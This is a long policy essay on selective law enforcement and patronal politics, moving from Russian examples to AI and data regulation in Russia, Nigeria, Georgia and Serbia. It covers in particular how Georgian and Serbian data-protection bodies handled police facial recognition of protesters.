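Ledeneva's explanation in *Unwritten rules* (2001) starts with written rules that contradicted each other or that nobody could afford to follow. Before Russia's tax reforms, the nominal taxes on a business could add up to more than its entire revenue, so most firms evaded some of them to survive. The state could not punish everyone, so officials had to choose whom to punish, and they did so on grounds that had little to do with the offence. Everyone else could still be punished at any time, a condition Ledeneva calls suspended punishment.

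Where rules are enforced selectively, a company director has more reason to fear offending an official than breaking the tax code. Ledeneva describes high-ranking officials phoning bankers and industrialists to ask for large donations when the government faced an unexpected expense. Directors who asked why risked interference in their business. Refusing didn't have to be illegal for officials to punish it, because the fire brigade, the tax police or the sanitation department could always find a violation of some other law.

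Selective enforcement is older than the post-Soviet market economy. Production targets had the force of law, and Soviet factory managers commonly padded their reports to meet them. Hendley (2011), in *Varieties of Legal Dualism*, explains that prosecutors rarely pursued managers who stayed in favour. But the Communist Party kept careful records, and when a manager became inconvenient, it used the evidence it had previously ignored.

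Rogov, in *Switch on, switch off*, makes the stronger claim that the Russian state writes rules that provoke people to break them, then bargains with each offender over permission. Russian traffic police, for example, used to stand at fixed posts and check documents instead of patrolling for dangerous drivers. An officer who reduced the number of offences would have had fewer chances to bargain. Permission is always temporary, so companies must keep renewing it. Rogov expects them to spend money on permission rather than on running their business better, since the state can take away a well-run business too. An AI company that thought this way would build relationships with ministry officials and neglect its testing.

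AI rules can easily turn everyone into a violator, because terms such as "bias" and "adequate risk management" have no agreed measure. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required the training data of high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which hardly any large dataset is. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". A state that copied the proposal instead of the Act would have put almost every developer in violation. An impartial regulator could fix this by publishing guidance on how many errors it would tolerate. Officials who hold punishment in reserve would lose a useful power by doing so, which gives them a reason to leave the rule as it is.

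### Telephone calls and patrons

Members of the Russian elite call the whole arrangement *sistema*, or "the system". Ledeneva told Robert Coalson of Radio Free Europe that people use the word as shorthand for methods of governing that they would rather not name. Where institutions work badly, leaders rely on personal networks. Vladimir Putin put trusted people in charge of important projects, such as the Olympic village at Sochi, and made sure they finished on time. Ledeneva calls this a modernisation trap, because the networks deliver the project but weaken the institutions that should have delivered it. If a president put a trusted friend in charge of a national AI platform, the friend might well finish it, but a regulator could hardly order changes to it.

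Telephone law is the practice of deciding court cases on informal instructions from powerful people. In *Телефонное право в России* ("Telephone law in Russia"), Natalia Shushanyan and Ledeneva reported a June 2007 survey of 1,600 Russians. Asked what besides the law most influenced judges, 55% named bribes and personal gain, 47% named connections and requests from acquaintances, and 29% named the status of the parties. Only 6% thought that judges were influenced by nothing but the law.

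Such surveys measure what people believe, and people can believe corruption is far worse than they have experienced. Shushanyan and Ledeneva cite another Russian study in which 86% of people thought most officials were corrupt, while 23% said their household had paid a bribe in the past two years. In their own survey, however, the 13% who had dealt with the courts were more negative than the rest, and 69% of them named bribes.

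An official can pressure a judge by phone without making a threat. Sergei Pashin, a former judge quoted by Shushanyan and Ledeneva, imagined a mayor calling a judge about a large debt the judge owes. The mayor offers to overlook the debt, then mentions that the judge's court will hear his defamation case tomorrow. Pashin said the mayor always wins. The judge, too, is living under suspended punishment. The experts Shushanyan and Ledeneva interviewed didn't think officials dictate every case, but believed officials could find a way to influence any particular case if they needed to. Many judges need no call because they already know what their superiors expect.

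Maria Popova's *Politicians' Capacity to Pressure the Courts* finds that Russian and Ukrainian politicians could pressure judges through the same informal means from the late 1990s, although the two countries' formal institutions differed.

The political scientist Henry Hale defines patronal politics as politics in which people exchange concrete rewards and punishments through chains of personal acquaintance, and abstract principles matter less (quoted in Cosmonaut's *Henry Hale's Theory of Patronal Politics*, 2020). In *Patronal Politics and the Great Power of Expectations* (2014), Hale compares corruption in such societies to the body's lifeblood rather than a tumour, because it connects the state, the economy and private life and keeps them working. A reformer who simply removed it would also disrupt services that people depend on.

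Hale's theory also explains why a patron can seem invincible one year and powerless the next. Clients obey a patron they expect to stay in power, since only that patron will be able to reward or punish them later. Once they expect the patron to fall, they look for another. A regulator's willingness to fine a company may therefore change before an election or a succession, even if the law and the company's conduct stay the same.

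### Bad governance as a choice

Gel'man (2022), in *The Politics of Bad Governance in Contemporary Russia*, argues that some leaders govern badly on purpose because it lets them extract rents, meaning income from controlling the state rather than from producing anything. Gel'man describes an "overregulated state" that has a great many rules, most of them poor, and applies them selectively. It leaves companies only as much independence as the leadership allows, and the leadership can withdraw it at any moment. Selective enforcement might instead be unplanned, with officials taking advantage of hastily written laws and contradictions between ministries.

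Poverty does not explain the Russian case well. Gel'man compares Russia with Burkina Faso, one of the poorest countries in Africa, on six international indicators and finds that Russia did worse on five, including corruption and the rule of law. Russia did better only on government effectiveness, scoring −0.06 to Burkina Faso's −0.58 in 2018 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. By these measures, the Russian state was more effective than that of a much poorer country but applied the law less evenly. The indicators rest partly on experts' opinions, so the comparison is rough.

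Gel'man also rejects the view that Russia's history makes bad governance inevitable. Some Russian reforms and state projects have succeeded, mostly where political leaders gave them priority. These successes are the best evidence for the theory, because they suggest that the state can do better when its leaders want it to. They are weaker evidence about the intent behind any single rule, because officials may profit from a vague law that its drafters wrote in good faith.

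If Gel'man is right, a selectively enforced law is not just for show, because officials intend to use it, though not against everyone, and a few severe, well-publicised cases help them. It would then be a mistake to count those cases as proof of real oversight.

### Why a higher fine may not help

An invented example can show how selective enforcement affects a company's choices. A law requires companies to test their AI systems, which costs 20 a year. Loyalty to a patron, in the form of donations and jobs for relatives, costs 10. The fine for skipping the tests is 100. The regulator fines loyal violators with probability 0.02 and disloyal ones with probability 0.6, so the enforcement ratio described earlier is 30.

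The example also assumes that compliance does not protect disloyal companies. An inspector told to find a violation will find one, so a disloyal company that has done its tests still has a 0.6 chance of a fine, while a loyal company that has done its tests pays no fine.

| Company's choice | Total expected cost, fine of 100 | Total expected cost, fine of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal, skips the tests | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
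| Loyal, does the tests | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Disloyal, skips the tests | 60 | 240 |
| Disloyal, does the tests | 20 + 60 = 80 | 20 + 240 = 260 |

The cheapest choice is to stay loyal and skip the tests. Suppose parliament quadruples the fine to make companies take testing seriously. The loyal violator's cost rises from 12 to 18, still below the 20 that the tests alone would cost, while the disloyal violator's expected fine rises from 60 to 240. The higher fine produces no additional testing, but it makes violating the rules without a patron much riskier.

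Patrons can charge more for protection when fines rise. If the fine is 100, a company would pay up to 58 for protection, because protection reduces its expected fine from 60 to 2. If the fine is 400, it would pay up to 232. Raising fines that are as low as Kazakhstan's could therefore make patrons richer without making AI systems safer.

If compliance is a reliable defence, higher fines weaken patrons instead of strengthening them. A company without a patron could then spend 20 on tests and be safe from fines. Loyalty without testing would still be cheaper, costing 12 in total when the fine is 100 and 18 when it is 400. But the most a patron could charge before testing became cheaper would fall from 18 to 12 as the fine rose from 100 to 400. With a fine above 500, testing would be the cheapest choice. A fine of 100 would have the same effect if the regulator fined more than 10% of loyal violators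 instead of 2%.

The numbers are not estimates for any real country, and they leave out the harm a fine does to a company's reputation. They also assume that the patron is secure. Suppose instead that the patron has a one-in-five chance of falling during the year, which would leave its clients exposed as disloyal. With a fine of 100, the loyal violator's total cost rises from 12 to 23.6. The company should now do its tests if compliance is a defence, but would do better to look for a second patron if it is not.

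### Ordinary cases and sensitive ones

Ordinary Russians increasingly used the courts, despite the country's famous political trials. *'Telephone Law' and the 'Rule of Law'* (Hendley, 2009) shows that the courts of general jurisdiction decided 3.9 million civil cases in 1997 and 9 million in 2007. Yet fewer than one person in five told pollsters that they trusted the courts.

Hendley interviewed 39 people in Moscow and Saratov in 2007. Few gave telephone law as their reason for avoiding court. They worried more about the time, money and stress involved, as people do in countries with stronger courts. They distinguished disputes between ordinary people from disputes that involved the state or someone powerful. They thought they had a fair chance in the first kind, although many believed that a bribe could decide even these. A student whose stepmother had tried to have her evicted said that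 nobody feared the stepmother, who had no money, "so everything was legal". A pensioner who had filed ten lawsuits in six years called suing the state practically useless.

Thirty-nine volunteers are not a representative sample of Russians, and a growing caseload does not prove that judges decide fairly, but Hendley's later research supports the same conclusion. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's summary of her 2017 book *Everyday Law in Russia*, judges pay close attention to the law in mundane disputes, which make up the vast majority of cases. Telephone law can coexist with this because powerful people take an interest in few cases and do not need to control the others.

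Most disputes never reach a judge, and connections matter more outside court. Hendley held 29 focus groups in five places for *Varieties of Legal Dualism* and concluded that *blat*, the exchange of favours among acquaintances, affected ordinary Russians' behaviour more than political interference did. Some people nevertheless insisted that officials obey the law.

These findings suggest that routine AI rules could work tolerably well even in a state where powerful people stand above the law. A judge might fairly decide whether a bank owed a customer an explanation for an automated refusal, or whether a supplier had delivered a faulty system to a shop. The same judge might rule differently on police facial recognition or on a credit model belonging to a minister's relative. Neither kind of case alone would then show how well the AI law works overall.

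The subject of a dispute does not determine whether it is routine or sensitive. In the invented welfare office, even a claim over one month's benefit can be sensitive, because the claimant is suing the state and a judgment could expose the whole algorithm. A dispute between two small companies can also become sensitive halfway through if one of them finds a protector. Routine cases are still useful because they give judges and lawyers practice with AI, and give companies some reason to believe that testing their systems will protect them.

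### Sparing people to win their votes

Officials sometimes ignore violations for reasons other than rewarding friends. Latin American politicians' tolerance of squatters and street vendors is an example of forbearance, a term that *Forbearance* (Holland, 2016) uses only where the state could enforce the law and can withdraw its leniency later. In Princeton University's interview *'Forbearance as Redistribution'* (2017), Holland separates leniency towards the rich, who may offer bribes or campaign money in return, from the leniency towards the poor that wins votes, especially in districts where most voters are poor.

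Forbearance of this kind can do some good. A city might choose not to enforce a rule against delivery riders sharing app accounts verified by face recognition, because undocumented riders would otherwise lose their only income. The riders don't need to know anyone at city hall to benefit, whereas a patron's clients are protected only while they remain loyal.

Forbearance can merge with using the law to control people, since a mayor who can evict street vendors at any time can also demand that they attend a rally. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to find out what happens to vendors who support the opposition. The mayor is practising forbearance towards a whole group if the police leave these vendors alone too, but is using the law to control individuals if only they lose their pitches. Training more inspectors would not end either practice, but welfare payments might reduce the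 need for forbearance by giving poor people another source of support.

### LinkedIn and the Russian data law

Russia's data-localisation law, in force since September 2015, is one of the best-known digital examples of uneven enforcement. It requires organisations that collect Russian citizens' personal data to store it in databases in Russia. Foreign websites rarely ask users for their citizenship, so many could not tell whose data the law covered. The communications ministry suggested that companies in doubt could treat all personal data they collected in Russia as citizens' data.

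LinkedIn, an American professional networking site, did not move its data. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, sued, and a Moscow district court ruled against LinkedIn in August 2016. The company lost its appeal in November, and Russian internet providers blocked the site a week later. Facebook, Twitter and Google, which had many more users or much more influence, were treated differently.

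| Company | Main measures under the localisation rules |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Blocked in November 2016 |
| Facebook | Fined 3,000 roubles (about $50) in 2019 for not reporting on its plans, then 4 million in 2020 and 15 million in 2021 |
| Twitter | Fined 3,000 roubles in 2019 on the same ground, then 4 million in 2020 and 17 million in 2021 |
| Google | Fined 3 million roubles in 2021 |

Facebook and Twitter stayed online for more than five years after Russia blocked LinkedIn, although neither had satisfied the regulator about where it kept Russian users' data. Russia blocked both in March 2022, just after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The authorities cited Facebook's restrictions on Russian state media as the reason for blocking it, and they did not base either decision on the data localisation law.

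LinkedIn had broken the law, but other companies that had also broken it were treated more leniently. Roskomnadzor pointed to LinkedIn's record of data leaks, and hackers had stolen the passwords of more than 100 million accounts, but the law governed where data was stored, not how well it was protected. Disloyalty is not a convincing reason either, because LinkedIn was hardly a centre of opposition, and Facebook and Twitter carried much more criticism of the government. LinkedIn was probably an easy company to make an example of. It had about six million Russian users and no office in the country, and blocking it warned larger companies without annoying most of the public.

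The invented example of loyal and disloyal companies therefore fits this case only in part. Officials also consider how enforcement could hurt them, and they may spare a critic with 50 million users while punishing a harmless company with few. The parallel with suspended punishment is closer, because Facebook and Twitter operated for years under a law that the state could have used to block them at any time.

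Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan have similar laws. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2022) find in *Against the Grain* that governments increasingly use such laws as a tool against technology companies, which have little recourse if they think they are treated unfairly. Kazakhstan has required local storage of personal data since 2016 but has preferred to negotiate with American platforms rather than expel them. In 2021 Facebook gave the Kazakh government access to its system for reporting content that breaks local law. Facebook offers governments elsewhere a similar channel, so this may not have been a concession in return for leniency on storage.

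In November 2021 Uzbekistan's communications inspectorate restricted Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and other services for breaking a law that required them to store Uzbek users' data locally. Millions of people used these services. The government restored access within hours and dismissed the head of the inspectorate, whose actions it called mistaken and uncoordinated. The head would probably have kept the job if the inspectorate had not enforced the law against those services, and the next head had good reason to ask before acting.

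### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

Nigeria has imposed some of the largest digital penalties of any developing country, all on a foreign company. In May 2021 its Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission began investigating WhatsApp, owned by the American company Meta, over a new privacy policy. In July 2024 the commission concluded that Meta had abused its dominant position, shared Nigerians' data without proper consent and treated them worse than users in Europe. It ordered the company to change these practices and pay $220 million. A specialised tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025.

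The data protection authority separately fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025 over targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and ordered it to seek approval before transferring Nigerians' personal data abroad. Meta called that demand unrealistic and went to court. The two sides settled in October 2025, so the judge never ruled on whether the order was lawful. The advertising regulator wanted another $37.5 million for advertisements it had not approved, which brought the total to about $290 million. Meta said in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria.

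There are good reasons to think this was real enforcement. The commission spent three years on its inquiry, Meta could answer the accusations, and a separate body reviewed the decision. India's competition authority also fined Meta over the same change to WhatsApp's policy, so Nigeria was not alone in objecting to it. Besides imposing a fine, the order required WhatsApp to give Nigerians more control over their data. The case also carried risk for the government, because many small Nigerian businesses sell through Meta's platforms and would have suffered if the company had left.

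Meta was also a convenient target. It has no political base in Nigeria and no family ties to the ruling party, and a penalty in dollars brings in foreign currency, which the country is short of. The government had also acted against another foreign platform. In June 2021, a month after the WhatsApp inquiry began, it suspended Twitter for seven months, days after Twitter had deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. Different bodies opened the inquiry and suspended Twitter, under different rules, so the timing is only weak evidence that the inquiry was politically motivated.

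The evidence on whether Nigeria penalizes foreign companies more heavily than domestic ones is mixed. In 2024 its data protection authority fined Fidelity Bank 555.8 million naira, then about $350,000. Meta's $220 million penalty was some 600 times as large. The gap is much smaller relative to total revenue, because the bank's fine was 0.1% of its 2023 revenue and Meta's penalty was about 0.16% of its worldwide revenue for that year. Relative to Meta's revenue in Nigeria, however, its penalty was far heavier than the bank's. The two cases also arose under different laws, and one bank can't show how the authorities treat domestic firms in general. They have acted against some others, including online lenders that shamed borrowers by messaging their contacts.

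Rules are harder to enforce against public bodies. In 2024 Nigerian journalists and the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative reported that websites were selling access to citizens' identity records for as little as 100 naira, a few US cents. The state agency that keeps those records denied any breach of its database. The data protection authority said it would investigate, but no penalty against the agency seems to have become public.

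Both readings of the Meta case may be correct. Meta may have broken the law, and the regulators may also have found it easier to pursue than a governor's business partner. The case shows that Nigerian regulators can run a long investigation, defend it before a tribunal and penalise one of the world's richest companies. Meta's wealth gives it one kind of power, but the penalties do not show that the regulators can act against people with political power at home. If the same regulators do not investigate a ministry's database or AI system, lack of skill will be a less convincing excuse.

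## What happens to a watchdog when the state is the one being watched?

A regulator takes little risk at home when it fines a foreign company, but more when it investigates the police, because it depends on the state it is investigating for its budget, powers and existence. Data protection authorities in Georgia and Serbia both had to deal with police use of facial recognition, which compares a face on camera with a database of photographs. Georgia's authority opened an inquiry but seems to have published no findings, and parliament then abolished the authority. Serbia's ruled against the interior ministry, and the government dropped a draft law that would have legalised the technology, but the ministry reportedly installed the technology anyway.

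### Georgia's data protection authority

Georgia set up a specialised data protection body in 2013. By 2020 it was called the State Inspector's Service, and it sometimes ruled against ministries. Civil.ge's *Justice Ministry, Penitentiary Service Fined for Violation of Personal Data Protection Law* reports that the inspector fined the Justice Ministry and the prison service 500 lari each after they released footage of a meeting between inmates and the ombudsperson's staff. The inspector also fined the Interior Ministry for storing data on minor offences without legal grounds, according to the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association (GYLA).

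In 2022 Georgia's parliament dissolved the State Inspector's Service and split its work between the Special Investigation Service, which would investigate crimes by police and other officials, and the Personal Data Protection Service, which would supervise the use of personal data. Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026) describes the data protection body as a product of Georgia's commitments to the EU and recommendations from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which almost all European states belong. The Georgian transparency group IDFI writes in *Massive Surveillance of Protesters and Inadequate Response* (2025) that local and international institutions saw the reorganisation mainly as persecution of the old service's head. Both accounts may be right, since a government can use the same law to meet a European commitment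 and remove an awkward official.

The new Service could do its job in ordinary cases. *Georgia's Personal Data Protection Law*, a 2026 article on its early decisions, finds that enforcement of the data protection law in force since March 2024 was developing gradually. Digital Watch's *Ministry of Interior of Georgia fined for violating personal data processing* reports that the Service also fined the Interior Ministry 500 lari (about €160) for putting unnecessary personal details in the files of 43 people arrested at a protest.

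### How the police identified protesters

On 28 November 2024 Georgia's prime minister suspended the country's EU accession process until 2028, and protesters began gathering daily outside parliament on Rustaveli Avenue in Tbilisi. Parliament soon raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 lari to 5,000 (about €1,620) and banned protesters from covering their faces.

The police bought cameras at the same time. BIRN, a network of investigative journalists in the Balkans, reports that the authorities paid roughly 85,000 lari (€27,000) in December 2024 for 30 Chinese-made facial-recognition cameras. According to procurement records cited by the Democracy Research Institute, police units and the city of Tbilisi together bought cameras and licences worth about $1.2 million from that month on, including 251 facial-recognition cameras from the Chinese company Dahua. By April 2026 the ministry's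 national network had 9,822 cameras, of which 2,589 read number plates. Separate software can search for faces in ordinary footage, so the number of cameras with built-in facial recognition matters less than it seems.

The Interior Ministry already had such software. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced*, an investigation published in June 2026, traced six contracts for a Russian program called Polyface. The first dates from 2013, the year Georgia founded its data protection body. A 2018 contract allowed 30 officials to use the program at once, and a later one removed the limit.

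The ministry's emergency centre, known as 112, records the protest. Police officers request the footage, citing "official necessity", and upload it to what their reports call a special electronic program. The program compares faces with official photographs, and the police send the resulting name to a court. A protester may hear of the case only weeks later. One lecturer told AlgorithmWatch that a court had called her about a road she had allegedly blocked two and a half months earlier.

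The police reports that IDFI examined did not mention facial recognition, and the government said that it used the technology only at airports and borders, according to ID Tech Wire's *Georgia expands surveillance network amid privacy and security concerns*. IDFI inferred its use from the steps the officers described. A defence lawyer told AlgorithmWatch that a prosecutor had mentioned artificial intelligence in court before a colleague told her to be quiet. The government's claim became hard to believe in July 2026, when a minister promised facial recognition cameras "not only on Rustaveli Avenue" but all over Georgia.

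It is less clear how automated the process is. IDFI watched about 20 hours of footage from two cameras and concluded that an operator was moving them by hand. AlgorithmWatch saw signs of manual control in one clip and of automatic or partly automatic scanning in another. The difference matters for selective enforcement because an operator who chooses which faces to zoom in on influences who can be fined.

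Nobody outside the ministry seems to know how many people it has identified this way. GYLA counted at least 2 million lari in fines by March 2025, equal to 400 fines at the full rate. The Social Justice Center, another Georgian human rights group, wrote that thousands of people had been fined based on 112's recordings. BIRN interviewed one man with 74 fines worth 370,000 lari. According to Daily Excelsior's *Russia-like crackdown in Georgia is targeting protesters, rights activists and the media*, the journalist Mariam Nikuradze received four fines, although she said she was only covering the protests.

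AlgorithmWatch concludes that surveillance broke the protest movement where physical force had failed. Several of its interviewees stopped attending because of the cameras. But the authorities also froze the funds that had paid protesters' fines, and later made blocking a road a criminal offence, so the cameras alone can't explain the smaller crowds. Hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, were still gathering every evening in June 2026.

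### Whether the law allowed it

Georgian law gives biometric data, such as the measurements of a face, stronger protection than most other personal data. The police may process it only on grounds listed in the law, and IDFI points out that the list does not include administrative offences such as blocking a road. These are minor offences that carry fines or short detention without a criminal trial.

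The list ends with "other cases" provided for by legislation. The Social Justice Center explains that an amendment to the Code of Administrative Offences on 6 February 2025 allowed the police to photograph, fingerprint and record people to identify an offender. The center accepts that this created a formal basis for using biometric data, but argues that facial recognition was still disproportionate because officers at the protest could have asked people for identification. The Democracy Research Institute says the system rests on ministerial orders, which it considers too vague to limit who may search the data or how long the police may keep it.

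The police had therefore been fining people from video for about two months before parliament gave them the power to do so. In those months they probably acted outside the law or relied on a very broad reading of its security exception. Parliament then changed the law to fit the informal practice, so the practice no longer had to override it.

### Eight complaints and two inspections

Georgian organisations asked the Personal Data Protection Service at least three times to act, in the first months of the protests or shortly before them.

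| Request | What the Service did |
|---|---|
| The Social Justice Center asked about cameras at a rally of the ruling party, Georgian Dream, on 23 October 2024 | Opened no investigation, because the cameras were no longer there |
| Eight people, with IDFI's help, complained between 4 February and 17 March 2025 about how the ministry had used their images | Left all eight complaints unreviewed, because court cases against the complainants were under way |
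| GYLA asked on 10 February 2025 for an inspection of the Interior Ministry | Opened two inspections on 18 February 2025 |

Waiting for a court makes some sense, since two bodies could otherwise reach conflicting conclusions about the same footage. But the courts were deciding whether someone had blocked a road, and the complainants wanted to know whether the ministry had handled their images lawfully. By waiting, the Service also excluded the people best placed to complain, because protesters usually learned that a camera had identified them only when a court case began, and by then the Service would not hear them.

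The inspections were more promising. According to InterPressNews' *Personal data protection service*, one examined biometric processing through 112's cameras on Rustaveli Avenue and the other the ministry's special electronic program. IDFI welcomed both but thought them too narrow, because they left out questions such as whether the police could use 112's general video footage for minor offences at all.

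Unplanned inspections also had no deadline, the Social Justice Center notes, whereas the Service had to decide an individual's complaint within two months, or three with an extension. When the Service refused the complaints and opened inspections instead, it no longer had a deadline to meet. It may have had a good reason, because an inspection can cover a whole system, while a complaint usually concerns one person.

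In March 2025 the Service said it could not give even a preliminary assessment until both inspections were complete. It closed almost a year later, and no result of either inspection appears to be public. The Democracy Research Institute says the Service never answered GYLA's request in substance. The record supports this, although the institute does not mention the two inspections. The Service may have finished them and told only the ministry, but that would not have helped the people on camera.

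Ignorance is unlikely to explain the Service's silence. In its annual report for 2024, the Service wrote that law enforcement bodies processed more data than they needed and often kept incomplete logs of who had used it. Without complete logs, an inspector can't find out which officer searched for which protester. The Service also had the power to fine the ministry and had already done so over the 43 arrest files. A shortage of specialists could have slowed the inspections, but reviewing a complaint about a missing legal basis mainly requires a lawyer.

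IDFI says that Georgia's data protection body had always treated police surveillance with "fearful caution". Its head had reason to be cautious, because parliament had removed the previous inspector by abolishing the office. The body's behaviour suggests that it followed an unwritten rule without needing instructions, as many Russian judges do, but no one inside it has publicly described such a rule.

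### Abolition

On 17 December 2025 parliament voted 78 to 1 to abolish the Personal Data Protection Service from 2 March 2026 and move its powers to the State Audit Office, according to the Parliament of Georgia's *The Anti-Corruption Bureau and the Personal Data Protection Service to be annulled* (2025). The stated reason was to streamline institutions and save resources.

The law that abolished the data protection Service also abolished the Anti-Corruption Bureau, which had been useful to the government. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) describes how the bureau enforced a law on "foreign agents" against independent organisations. The Service had hardly troubled the government either. The government's critics see the abolition as an attack on oversight, but these facts weaken the idea that it was a punishment. The merger may therefore have been meant to save money, although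 the State Audit Office specialises in public spending and would have to learn how to investigate a face-matching system.

Other events fit the critics' explanation better. In June 2025 the authorities had dismantled the Special Investigation Service and given its work to the prosecutor's office. Parliament had created that service and the data protection authority in 2022 to replace the State Inspector, and by 2026 neither existed. Foreign audiences may also have mattered, because the government had less use for even a timid data protection authority once it had suspended Georgia's EU accession process.

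The Audit Office has one formal advantage, because the constitution protects it from abolition by ordinary law. But by early December 2026, nine months after it took on its new powers, there seems to have been no report of a decision by the office on police facial recognition. Meanwhile the government is expanding the system. *Georgia Plans Nationwide Facial Recognition Network and New Anti-Drone Defenses* (Georgia Today, 2026) reports that the minister Mamuka Mdinaradze announced the plan for cameras throughout the country at a briefing on 1 July and presented it as crime prevention. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that Russia's security services could gain access to the data. AlgorithmWatch found no confirmation that they had, but points out that Russian law can oblige the software's maker to cooperate with them.

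### Glukhin v. Russia

The main European ruling on facial recognition at protests concerns Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard cutout of a protester facing prison. Police found pictures online, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. Moscow was then building up its camera network, and Human Rights Watch's *Russia expands facial recognition despite privacy concerns* (2020) described plans to extend facial recognition to ten pilot cities despite a lack of regulation and oversight.

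In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. A state that interferes with private life must show that the interference was lawful, served a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. For facial recognition, the law must contain strong safeguards against abuse and detailed rules on when the police may use it. The court doubted that Russian law met this standard, but it decided the case on necessity. Glukhin had committed a minor offence and endangered nobody, so nothing justified such an intrusive way of finding him.

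By this standard, the amendment of February 2025 does not settle whether Georgia's practice is lawful, because an intrusion can be unnecessary even when the law clearly allows it. Georgia could argue, with some force, that people who block a main road disrupt the lives of others and a man with a cardboard figure does not. But IDFI found that the Interior Ministry had arranged alternative routes for traffic and never ordered the protesters to clear the road. Courts also fined people who had stepped onto the road long after others had blocked it.

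*Glukhin* also helps people prove that police used facial recognition when there is no record of it. The Russian police had kept none, and Russian law did not require them to. The court accepted that they had used the technology because the government offered no other explanation for how officers had identified Glukhin so quickly. A Georgian whose file mentions only a special electronic program could make the same argument.

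The court can declare a violation and order a state to pay damages, but it can't switch off the cameras itself. The governments of the Council of Europe's members then supervise the state's compliance. The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages, but Russia had left the Council in 2022 and passed a law against carrying out such judgments. Georgia is still a member, so its government would face pressure to pay and to change its practice. It could still pay the damages and keep the cameras, because the Council rarely uses its strongest sanctions, suspension and expulsion.

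A ruling against Georgia would also take years. Glukhin's case took more than three years at the European court alone, and applicants must normally try their own country's courts first. The Social Justice Center still urged everyone with a camera-based fine to complain to the Personal Data Protection Service, even if the complaint failed in Georgia, because it would help in an international case. A refusal can be useful evidence there, and a later government that wanted to cancel the fines could also use the record.

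### Serbia's commissioner

In 2019 Serbian officials announced that they were buying surveillance equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and police later installed several thousand cameras in Belgrade. The authorities admitted the cameras could recognise faces, according to CEPA's *A Disturbing Marriage*. Researchers pieced together details of the project from Huawei's own website, and the pages disappeared after the researchers made their findings public. Activists then started a campaign named after the "thousands of cameras".

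Serbian law required the Interior Ministry to assess how its face recognition surveillance system in Belgrade would affect people's rights and to send the assessment to the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection. Three civil society organisations, including SHARE Foundation, published an analysis finding that the assessment did not meet the legal requirements. SHARE's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* reports that the commissioner reached the same conclusion. SHARE also objected that the ministry had overestimated the system's effect on crime and had not shown that it was necessary. In 2021 a Serbian cybersecurity expert told Euronews that the commissioner had rejected two assessments from the ministry as not comprehensive enough. That year Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Biometrics in Belgrade* said that the commissioner's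 opinion and public pressure seemed to have stalled the system.

The government then tried to change the law. A draft policing law in September 2021 would have provided a legal basis for biometric surveillance. ANSA's *Serbia:NGO, concerns for law leading to 'total surveillance'* (2021) quotes Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French member of the European Parliament, calling on Serbia to withdraw the surveillance articles immediately. The ministry withdrew the draft within days. It tried again in 2022, and public pressure defeated that draft too, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia's surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*.

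The commissioner also completed an inspection, which the Georgian Service has not done as far as the public can tell. Dozens of Serbian protesters had received fines by post that referred to video footage, and RFE/RL reported in 2022 that the commissioner had found no use of facial recognition at the protests. That finding depended on what the ministry let the inspectors see, and because it favoured the ministry, it doesn't show that the commissioner could have imposed a penalty.

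Serbian authorities continued to acquire the technology without the law. The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026) cites an anonymous source in the Interior Ministry who said the ministry had bought and installed two facial recognition programs, FindFace from Russia and NeoFace Watch from Japan. The ministry did not comment. Earlier evidence supports the source's account, which would be weak on its own. The ministry's procurement plan for 2019 listed a facial recognition system from NeoFace's maker, researchers found a FindFace server in Serbia the same year, and a founder of FindFace's developer named Serbia as a client in 2020. None of this proves that police have used either program on protesters. The latest draft police law doesn't mention biometric technology.

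Other public bodies have bought similar equipment. NUNS, a Serbian journalists' association, describes a BIRN investigation into cameras on 200 buses in Novi Sad. The cameras send recordings to software that can recognise faces and store up to a million profiles. Experts told the journalists that Serbian law does not allow this. Privacy International's *Serbia’s Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns* reports that public institutions bought thousands of surveillance devices in five years, including for schools and hospitals.

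Serbian police also use products from Papillon, the Russian company behind Georgia's Polyface, to match fingerprints and faces in forensic work. The Geopost's *Serbian police used EU funds to buy technology* (2026) reports that about €1 million of EU money paid for an upgrade in October 2023, when the company was already under US restrictions but two months before the EU sanctioned it. Forensic matching is different from scanning a crowd, but a member of SHARE warned that the ministry could transfer the stored photographs to a system that does both.

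### What differed between the two countries

| Condition | Georgia | Serbia |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Parliament elected the head of the Service | Parliament elects the commissioner |
| What happened to the previous head | Lost the post when parliament dissolved the office in 2022 | Served until the end of a second term in 2018 |
| Protection from abolition | None beyond ordinary law | None beyond ordinary law |
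| Public allies | Civil society groups had to press the Service to act | Civil society groups and the commissioner reached the same conclusion |
| Outside pressure | The government had suspended its EU accession process | The government was still negotiating to join the EU |
| Timing | Police were already fining protesters | The ministry still wanted approval for its system |

The formal rules on appointment and abolition were similar, so they explain little of the difference. In each country, a parliament with a ruling-party majority chose the head of the office and could have abolished the office with an ordinary law. The treatment of their predecessors is a more plausible explanation. A Serbian commissioner could expect to survive a dispute with a ministry, while a Georgian one had recent reason to doubt it. The Serbian office also handles requests for official information, which gives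 journalists a reason to defend it.

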